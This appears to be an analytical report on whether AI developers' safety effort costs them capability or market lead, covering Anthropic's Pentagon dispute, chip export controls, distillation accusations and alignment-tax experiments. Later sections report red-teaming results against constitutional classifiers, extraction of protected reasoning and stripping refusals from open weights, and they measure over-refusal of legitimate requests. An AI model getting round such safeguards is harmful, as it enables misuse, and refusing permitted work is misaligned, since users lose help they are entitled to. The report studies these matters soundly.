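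Anthropic's origin fits this explanation well. Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which described practical research problems such as how to stop a system from gaming its objective. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, found that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly and predictably as developers increase its size, training data and compute. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish founded Anthropic in 2021 with several others who had worked at OpenAI. The founders had therefore worked on both scale and safety before Anthropic had a safety policy that could help or hurt its models.

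Other companies fit less well. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years, and in 2023, the year he founded xAI, he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. xAI went on to build one of the world's largest AI data centres, but the Future of Life Institute found no sign that it was engaging with existential risk. Meta also bought enormous computing capacity, while Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. The institute says the leaders of Mistral, the French developer with the lowest safety score, consistently downplay the risks of frontier models. But Mistral is a weaker counterexample because it hasn't matched xAI's or Meta's capability.

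Belief in scale, worry about risk and actual safety effort are therefore three separate things. Musk expressed the first two without building much of a safety team, and Meta bet on scale without much worry about risk. Every developer that trains the largest models has bet on scale, whatever it thinks about risk, so founding beliefs probably explain less about the differences among frontier companies than about the differences between those companies and everyone else. The error could be larger in a wider sample that included companies that never made the bet.

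Anthropic and xAI made roughly the same bet on scale but differ greatly in safety effort, so comparing them helps separate the two factors. But Anthropic is two years older and had almost twice as much compute at the end of 2025. An analyst could do somewhat better by scoring what founders wrote before they started their companies, because the companies' later success couldn't have influenced those texts. There would still be only a handful of founders to compare.

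### When worry about safety is a reason to speed up

Zarkesh argues that concern about safety can itself push a company to invest in capability. In this account, Anthropic was founded on the premise that the world would be better off if the people building artificial general intelligence understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. If employees believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They can then justify compromises on safety more easily, because falling behind would give influence to someone worse.

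According to Zarkesh, Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should do capability research at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk its position. The letter also describes an incentive to think badly of competitors, since the case for racing is weaker if they can be trusted.

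If this is right, worry about risk affects a company's capability in two ways. It leads to safety effort, which may slow the company down, and to a determination to lead, which speeds it up. Suppose the determination adds 4 points to a capability score and the safety effort subtracts 3. The worried company would score 1 point higher than an otherwise identical company without the worry. An observer might conclude that safety effort doesn't slow companies down, although the worried company would be 4 points ahead if it were just as determined but did no safety work.

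To measure the effect of safety effort, an analyst therefore has to imagine Anthropic with the same determination to lead but fewer tests and safeguards. Imagining Anthropic without its founders' worries answers a different question, and perhaps a meaningless one, because without those worries the founders might have stayed at OpenAI. Mission statements are a particularly poor measure of safety effort because they may reflect the determination to lead as much as the work that slows a company down.

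Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic accelerated its rivals by advancing the frontier, adding competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google, and building models that Chinese developers could learn from through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A company can speed up a whole industry without increasing its own lead, so data on leads would not show this effect.

The letter is one former employee's testimony, and it contains no estimate of how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic. It also credits the company with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, which a company that always put its lead first would not have done. The letter is most useful as evidence of how people inside the company reason. That reasoning had more influence when few others took artificial general intelligence seriously. Companies with little interest in safety are now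 also spending heavily to build it, so worry about risk probably explains less of the difference in investment.

### Which kind of care customers pay for

The distinction between mediators and confounders applies to customers as well as researchers. Contracts that a company wins because of its caution are a mediator, but large business customers it already had are a confounder if they then insisted on safeguards.

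"Trust" covers several things that a buyer might want, and they can conflict. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organizations that had arranged for it to store nothing, according to the Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Anthropic wanted the records to detect misuse, including attacks by people using a customer's stolen credentials. But a bank or hospital may trust a supplier less if it stores their confidential data, whatever the reason.

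On September 1 Anthropic announced a replacement designed with more than 100 customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The records would stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and eligible customers could go back to zero retention until the new system was ready. By November 23 enterprise customers could keep the data on their own servers (Bonifacic, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). Zarkesh lists the reversal among safety policies that gave way to competition, while Anthropic presents the new system as a way to combine privacy with monitoring. On either account, customers' reactions changed the safeguard, so a comparison made in December would miss any business Anthropic lost because of the original rule.

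Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to the retention rule, along with several unpopular models, a strong new model from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip. Outsiders can't separate these causes, but Anthropic might be able to, because the rule changed nothing for organizations whose data the company already kept. If spending by the organizations that lost zero retention fell relative to the others after June 9 and recovered after September 1, the rule would be the likely cause. Banks and hospitals differ from other customers in many ways, so Anthropic would also need to check that spending by the two groups had been growing at similar rates before June 9.

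### The dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest public case of a developer losing customers over limits on how its models are used is Anthropic's conflict with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

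Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

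Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| August 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Barred the measures permanently as punishment for protected speech |
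| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under the other law, by two votes to one |

ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the August ruling was still in force when the appeals court ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the court would probably grant the request.

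The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the most detailed commercial figures, which Anthropic's executives gave in statements to the courts in March. The company expected to lose more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Defense Department business almost immediately. One partner had switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in hoped-for revenue. The dispute had also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, a $15 million contract was on hold, and one customer had halved a $10 million contract. The deals outside the Defense Department total about $300 million. The chief financial officer thought the government's actions could reduce the whole company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

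Anthropic had reason to emphasize its losses when asking a court for protection, but it emphasized to customers how limited the order was. Four days before the company sued, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude directly in contracts with the department. This and the forecast of losses could both be true, since the forecast allowed for customers who might read the order more broadly than the law required. The San Francisco court blocked many of the measures within three weeks, so nobody saw what would have happened if they had stayed in force.

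Anthropic's revenue kept growing, from $4.8 billion in the first quarter, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, to about $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, based on Mowshowitz's figures. A loss of $150 million a year is about 0.2% of annualized third-quarter revenue. The $300 million in other deals is less than 1% of revenue for the nine months, even if none of the customers came back. A loss of $3 billion, one reading of "multiple billions", would have been about 9% of nine-month revenue. The growth doesn't rule out a loss of that size, because revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute.

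Investors did not abandon the company either. Fortune (2026) put its valuation at nearly $1 trillion in June, after a second clash with the government over its newest models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, so the documented losses are too small to have weakened its models noticeably. The larger risk is political. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

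The court statements also leave out any gains from the refusal. Some customers or researchers may have chosen Anthropic because it refused, but the company had no reason to count them in a lawsuit about damage. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement in the days after the refusal, so comparing the two companies' government revenue would combine Anthropic's loss with OpenAI's gain.

The dispute is a poor natural experiment for the effect of safety effort, because Anthropic had the same two limits before and after it. The government's response changed, so comparing the company's sales before and after March would measure the cost of the punishment, not of the limits themselves.

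The courts disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing it. If she is right, a company with the same limits that had not criticized the government might have lost only its Pentagon contract. The appeals court majority accepted the department's argument that the limits, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make Claude unreliable in military operations. If that was the real reason, any supplier that insisted on the same limits could expect similar treatment, and much more of the lost business would count as a cost of caution.

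## Export controls, open release and copying between companies

US export controls on advanced chips leave every Chinese developer with less compute than it would otherwise have, whatever its safety practices, whereas the Pentagon dispute affected one company because of limits it had chosen. Chinese developers also get low safety grades, partly for reasons unrelated to chips. In a ranking that combines US and Chinese developers, a lead that comes from hardware may therefore look like a result of safety effort.

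### Comparing companies within each country

The safety grades depend mainly on public documents, and countries differ in what they make companies publish. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require companies to assess the security of many public AI services and register them with the state, but outsiders see little of what the companies file. Chinese developers may therefore do safety work that the grades miss. Regulation can also raise a grade, as the institute believes it did for Z.ai.

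In the extreme case, pooling produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data reverses within each group. Here is an invented example with two countries, one with restricted access to chips.

| Imaginary developer | Chips | Safety effort | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plentiful | 3 | 58 |
| B | Plentiful | 2 | 60 |
| C | Restricted | 1 | 48 |
| D | Restricted | 0 | 50 |

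Within each country, the more careful developer scores 2 points lower. But a straight line fitted to all four developers rises by 3.6 points for each unit of safety effort, because the country with more chips also has the more careful developers.

Epoch AI's capability index covers all nine companies that the institute graded, so it allows the same check on real data. The table gives each company's best score as of July 17, 2026.

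| Company | Country | Safety score | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | 154.6 |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | 154.3 |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | 153.9 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | 152.0 |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | 153.6 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | 149.2 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | 142.5 |

Across the eight American and Chinese companies, the correlation between safety and capability scores is 0.90, and each additional safety point is associated with 5.0 more capability points. American companies average higher than Chinese ones on both safety (1.78 against 0.74) and capability (157.4 against 151.6). Subtracting each country's averages from its companies' scores removes the effect of any difference between the countries as a whole, including chip supply and disclosure rules. The slope then falls only to 4.6,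 so Simpson's paradox does not occur, and by this calculation national differences account for less than a tenth of the pooled slope.

The comparisons within each country are fragile, though. The correlation among the five American companies is 0.82, which isn't statistically significant in such a small sample, and it comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI are within a point of one another on capability, although their safety scores range from 0.65 to 2.01. The American companies also differ in compute, so comparing companies within the same country doesn't remove that confounder.

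The correlation for the Chinese companies is 0.93, but there are only three of them, and two have almost the same safety score. By August 2, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released better models, and the correlation had fallen to about −0.06.

Disclosure could affect the correlation more than the slope. Suppose that publishing less lowers Chinese companies' safety scores by a full point, without any difference in their safety work. Adding that point back would make the two countries' average scores almost equal and reduce the pooled correlation from 0.90 to 0.65. Differences in safety effort could then no longer explain the gap between the national averages.

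### Mistral as a test

Chip controls alone do not explain why some companies combine low safety grades with weaker models, because Mistral, a French company, shows the same combination without facing China's chip limits. Mistral has the lowest safety score of the nine companies, and its best model is almost 7 points behind DeepSeek's. The best American models passed Mistral's April 2026 score by December 2024, and DeepSeek passed it by September 2025.

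Export controls on China's chip supply don't explain why Mistral is low on both measures. A shortage of compute still might, because a company can be short of compute without any government restricting it. Adding Mistral to the other eight companies raises the slope from 5.0 to 6.2 capability points per safety point, a bigger change than removing the national differences made.

### How the controls changed developers' compute

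The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, cutting off Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips. An H800 can do about as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, and the first controls would barely show up in a count of H100-equivalents. A second set of rules stopped sales of the A800 and H800 in late 2023.

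Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of an H100's processing power. The US government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to let them resume that July. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned, and *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a May 2026 memo reaffirmed that ban.

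Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, effective November 19, 2026, to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips across connected sites.

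Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at about 750 H100s, roughly a thousandth of the compute that xAI used at the end of 2025. The rule also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, so much of the rule's effect on compute may come after it officially starts.

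An announced rule may also never be enforced. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A study that treated January 2025 as the start of tighter controls would be looking for the effects of licensing requirements that were never enforced.

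Estimates of Chinese compute miss part of what the November rule restricts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the chips companies own, assigns rented capacity to the cloud provider and excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese total. A developer that rented most of its compute in Malaysia could lose nearly all of it without changing that total.

### What a cut in compute can measure

Export controls are attractive as a natural experiment because they did not result from differences in safety effort between Chinese developers. But because the controls directly change access to compute, researchers can use them to study how compute affects capability and safety effort, not to isolate the effect of safety effort on a developer's lead.

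The invented effects from the earlier compute example (−3 capability points for each safety point, +15 for each million H100-equivalents) show why. Suppose a developer loses 100,000 H100-equivalents and drops some safety tests to protect its training runs, so its safety score falls by 0.2. Losing the chips lowers capability by 1.5 points and dropping the tests raises it by 0.6, so the net loss is 0.9 points.

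An analyst who divides the fall in capability by the fall in safety gets 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Each point of safety effort then appears to add 4.5 points of capability, when it actually removes 3. This calculation works only if the event affects the outcome solely through the variable of interest, a condition called the exclusion restriction. Chip controls violate it because losing chips makes a model weaker even if safety effort stays the same.

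The same figures do reveal two other numbers. A million chips raise the safety score by 2 points and raise capability by 9 points in total, including the loss from the extra safety work they pay for. If b is the effect of a safety point and c is the direct effect of a million chips, then:

c + 2b = 9

The true values, c = 15 and b = −3, fit this equation. So do c = 9 and b = 0, which would mean safety effort has no effect, and c = 5 and b = 2, which would mean it helps. More data on chip cuts would give more precise estimates of the 9 and the 2 but would not show which pair was right.

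The first reports on the November rule suggest that the effect of compute could be large. Moonshot, which rents its computing infrastructure, has released a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the company who expect the wait for a new model to be 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would gain another 7 points in six extra months, which is more than the gap between Moonshot and Anthropic in July. The 12-month wait is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot is already looking for suppliers in Europe and plans to evaluate Chinese processors.

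Z.ai's experience is harder to interpret. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in November. One person told The Business Times that the release was late partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers, and that the chip rule could delay it into 2027. Both obstacles grew in the same month, so comparing Z.ai before and after November would not separate their effects.

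A better study would compare developers that rented much of their compute abroad before November with developers that mostly used chips inside China. It would also need to check that the two groups were improving at similar rates before the rule, because rising Chinese capability may have helped prompt it.

### Why companies that trail release their weights

Chip limits may also have influenced how Chinese companies release their models. DW reports that Chinese firms facing American curbs focused on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, and that businesses, government services and consumer devices in China now use these models widely. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* gives a commercial reason for open release. By releasing the weights of its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot can spread the model far beyond the company's own computers and compete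 with American systems whose developers keep their weights private.

A company with the best model can charge for access, so it gives up more by letting everyone download it. Epoch AI's scores fit this explanation. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher and stayed private. Google released the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026, and the 31-billion-parameter version scored 12 points below Google's best private model. Moonshot, by contrast, released the weights of its strongest model.

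Open release limits what a developer can do about safety afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block accounts and add filters when someone finds a new danger. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model without these safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Some precautions still work better after release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot later did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But an open-weight developer can't match every safeguard that a closed one offers, and its safety grade may be lower as a result.

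A low safety score and a trailing position can both result from having fallen behind earlier. Suppose a company falls behind in 2025 and releases its model weights to win users. In 2026 it has fewer safeguards and is probably still behind, because companies rarely catch up in a year. Cases like this would create a correlation between low safety scores and weak positions even if safeguards had no effect on capability, which makes caution look more helpful than it is. Comparing companies that were equally far behind a year earlier would remove some of this error.

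Closed releases are also hard to score. Restricting access to a model counts as safety effort, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have strong commercial reasons to keep their best weights private even if they had no worries about misuse. Giving them full credit for this treats a decision that protects their revenue as a sacrifice for safety. An analyst could avoid the problem by comparing open-weight developers only with one another, but Moonshot, which had the best open-weight model in July, has no safety grade.

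### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI gave Kimi K3 a score of 157.3 when Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026, about 5 points below Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's score on March 5, so the best open-weight model was a little over four months behind the frontier. Across Kimi K3's 90% range, the lag is about three to seven months.

The gap has varied. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 reached a score that OpenAI's o1 had passed only about a month earlier. For Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the gap was five months.

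A gap in points depends more on the choice of test. In July, Kimi K3 was 3 points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. On version 4.3 of the index, from autumn 2026, the two leading closed models scored 53. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models, and their rankings imply scores between 42 and 47, or 6 to 11 points behind. New closed models account for part of the wider gap, and harder tests may account for some of the rest.

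These figures compare models that developers chose to release with open weights against models they kept closed, so they don't measure how much capability a company loses by releasing weights. If Anthropic had released the weights of Fable 5, the gap between open and closed models would have disappeared that day without anyone building a better model.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

Developers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training their own models on the closed models' answers. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper versions. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that a competitor could gain powerful capabilities this way in a fraction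 of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them itself. In April, the State Department ordered a global campaign to draw attention to the practice, according to a diplomatic cable described by WDEZ (2026).

On July 22, six days after Kimi K3 launched, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built the model by distilling Fable. He alleged that Moonshot ran an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched access methods to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about the distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

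*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote that Fable went public on July 1 and that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". Epoch AI dates Fable 5's release to June 9, which would have given Moonshot 37 days. The July date may refer to the model's return after the US government suspended it in June. Other AI experts called the accusation of IP theft political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

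Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, also thought that a few weeks was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. China's Commerce Ministry made a similar point about timing, and said that the accusation lacked evidence and that many American companies distill Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET). For example, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its own model, according to Gordon (2026) in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*.

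Because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the timing is a strong argument against Moonshot having built all of it from Fable's answers. It is a weaker argument against a smaller role for Fable in the last stage of training, and it has no bearing on whether Moonshot copied earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged five months before. Moonshot credits its own changes to the model's architecture. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell how much each source contributed to Kimi K3's score.

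Z.ai's delay is some of the better public evidence that copying affects a developer's speed, because better defences could delay GLM-5.5 only if distillation had been helping. The explanation comes from one anonymous person, who said the defences were only part of the reason. Radar Digital adds that Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models when it had trouble getting data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On November 20 OpenAI published internal tests in which attempts to extract a model's protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

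Defences against distillation complicate the definition of safety effort. Anthropic argues that blocking distillation reduces harm because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Blocking it also protects Anthropic's business. If this counts as safety effort, then some safety effort could directly increase a developer's lead.

### How a delay and a copy produce the same gap

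Copying is a form of interference, because the follower's result depends on what the leader releases. Suppose two developers' models each improve by 1 point a month. The leader's public model scores 160 points, and the follower's scores 154. Over the next three months, the leader might hold back its new model for testing, or release it, and the follower might gain 3 extra points by copying it.

| What happens | Leader's public score | Follower's score | Public gap |
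|---|---|---|---|
| No delay and no copying | 163 | 157 | 6 |
| Leader delays | 160 | 157 | 3 |
| Follower copies the new model | 163 | 160 | 3 |
| Leader delays, so the follower can't copy | 160 | 157 | 3 |

The gap halves in each of the last three rows. Someone who sees only the ranking could blame the leader's caution for a loss that copying caused, or suspect copying when testing had delayed the leader. The leader's scores can help distinguish the two, because they fall below its usual rate of progress only when it delays. But this requires a good forecast of where the leader would have been, and companies release models too irregularly to make a precise one.

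The effect of a delay also depends on whether the rival copies. If the rival never copies, the delay shrinks the public gap from 6 points to 3. If the rival would have copied the new model, the gap is 3 points either way, so the delay has no effect on the ranking. In that case, the leader's unreleased model, at 163, gives it a private lead of 6 points instead of the 3 it would have had after releasing the model.

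If the leading companies that take the most care over safety are also copied the most, rankings will understate the lead their own work would have given them. A follower with few safeguards can then have a strong model because another company paid for much of the research. Correcting for this would require knowing how much of the follower's score came from training on answers from the leader's model. Anthropic has reported more than 23 million exchanges that it links to distillation by Moonshot, but that count doesn't measure how many points the exchanges added to Moonshot's scores.

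## What safeguards cost when the rest of the model is held fixed

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by comparing two versions of the same model, one built with a safeguard and one without. The developer builds both in the same country with the same staff and chips, and copies no more from rivals for one than for the other. Any difference between their scores that is too large to be chance therefore comes from the safeguard. This is as close as anyone can get to observing both Y(high) and Y(low), although Y here is one model's score rather than a company's lead.

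### What the alignment tax includes

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer), gives an exact definition of the tax. Let J(θ) be a model's score on reasoning tests, θ₀ its parameters before safety training and θ its parameters afterwards:

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

The tax is the size of Δ when Δ is negative, and zero when the score stays the same or rises. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes what an experiment should test.

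The tests behind J should leave out any skill that the safeguard is meant to remove, because the tax is only the unintended loss of other skills. A model that can no longer explain how to make a pathogen more infectious has lost a capability, but that loss is the purpose of the safeguard.

A safeguard can also take time to apply, use extra computing power and make the model refuse legitimate requests. These drawbacks are measured in different units (benchmark points, share of requests refused, percentage of compute, days), so they don't add up to a single number. A safeguard can have almost no effect on one measure and a very large effect on another.

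*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea of such losses to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022 OpenAI found that training its InstructGPT models on human ratings lowered their scores on some reading and translation tests, and that mixing in ordinary training text recovered much of the loss. Because that training taught the models to follow instructions in general, the losses don't isolate the effect of safety training. The models are also far out of date.

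### Removing dangerous text before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer can keep a model ignorant of biological weapons by deleting the relevant text before training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on a full dataset and the others on filtered versions. All had the same design, and each processed 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

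The filter searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest version deleted every document with at least two matches, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main dataset and 9.4% in a smaller one used for the last stage of training. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the smaller dataset and keep the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

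On one test of knowledge related to biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still lacked most of this knowledge after the researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The researchers found no loss of unrelated skills on questions about 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

The filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training and took about a day and a half to run on 80 H100 chips. OpenAI's compute grew roughly 12% a month in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer makes up a 1% loss in two or three days.

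A frontier developer might lose more than this experiment suggests. The researchers made up for the deleted documents by training the filtered models on some of the remaining ones more than once, which works less well for a company that is already short of good text. They also stopped training while the models were still weak, and mostly tested them with short questions. Deleting 8% of documents could make a much stronger model worse at laboratory research without lowering its score on a law or history exam.

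When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage about as well as an unfiltered model could. A developer whose models can search the web would need a second safeguard, so the cost of filtering alone understates the cost of adequate protection.

### Safety training of reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in *Safety Tax*. They used three reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters, all built on the same base model, and trained each to refuse harmful requests by going through 1,000 examples five times. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with a short stock thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long passages of reasoning.

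The table shows each model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

| Model | Safety examples | Science score before | Science score after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.6% | 35.4% | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.6% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
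| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 55.6% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 55.6% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 49.5% | 34.8% | 29.5% | 1.2% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 49.5% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 30.5% |

s1.1-32B's average score on this test and two in mathematics fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal. The base model had scored 40.8% before reasoning training, so training on short refusals erased more than the entire gain from reasoning training. These losses came from only 10 to 15 minutes of safety training on eight chips.

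Huang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable. LIMO32B lost 8 points with SafeChain, yet gave slightly more harmful answers than before. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, though its behaviour also improved less than that of s1.1-32B. The same safeguard can evidently lower scores a lot or very little, depending on the model and the training examples.

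The training recipe probably caused much of the damage. Five rounds of training on short, stock reasoning may teach a model to stop reasoning, and the safety examples included no science or mathematics problems to maintain those skills. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes a final training stage that combined harmlessness and reasoning. A company that saw its best model lose 31 points would change the recipe before releasing the model.

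Other researchers disagree even about whether safety examples help or harm reasoning. *SafeChain* had reported that its examples improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce the improvement. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the loss in reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax* lists several methods, including shortening the reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$*, from November 2026, picks examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check. The 2025 survey found that earlier remedies had reduced the loss without removing it.

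### Filters around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate, smaller models that screen conversations and stop them if they turn to subjects such as making chemical weapons. Because the main model's parameters don't change, its answers are as good as before whenever the classifiers don't block them. The drawbacks are that the classifiers wrongly block some requests and take computing power to run.

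*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that adding classifiers to a model made it refuse an extra 0.38% of real user requests and increased the compute needed to run it by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to trick it into giving dangerous information, compared with 14% without them. An earlier prototype, which refused far more requests than this system, produced the paper's best-known result by withstanding more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers.

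A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute that the classifiers need. Their final system begins with a probe, a simple calculation on the signals that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a second check. The table compares this system with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and two intermediate ones. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

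| System | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | User requests refused | Serious flaws per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the apparent improvement came from something other than the new design. The two intermediate systems refused even fewer requests than the final one. The reduction in compute is much more impressive and did not weaken security, although the flaw rates are based on 1 to 13 flaws per system.

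The refusal rate is an upper limit on the harm to legitimate users, because some refused requests were dangerous. The developer partly chooses this rate, since a stricter setting blocks more attacks and more legitimate questions.

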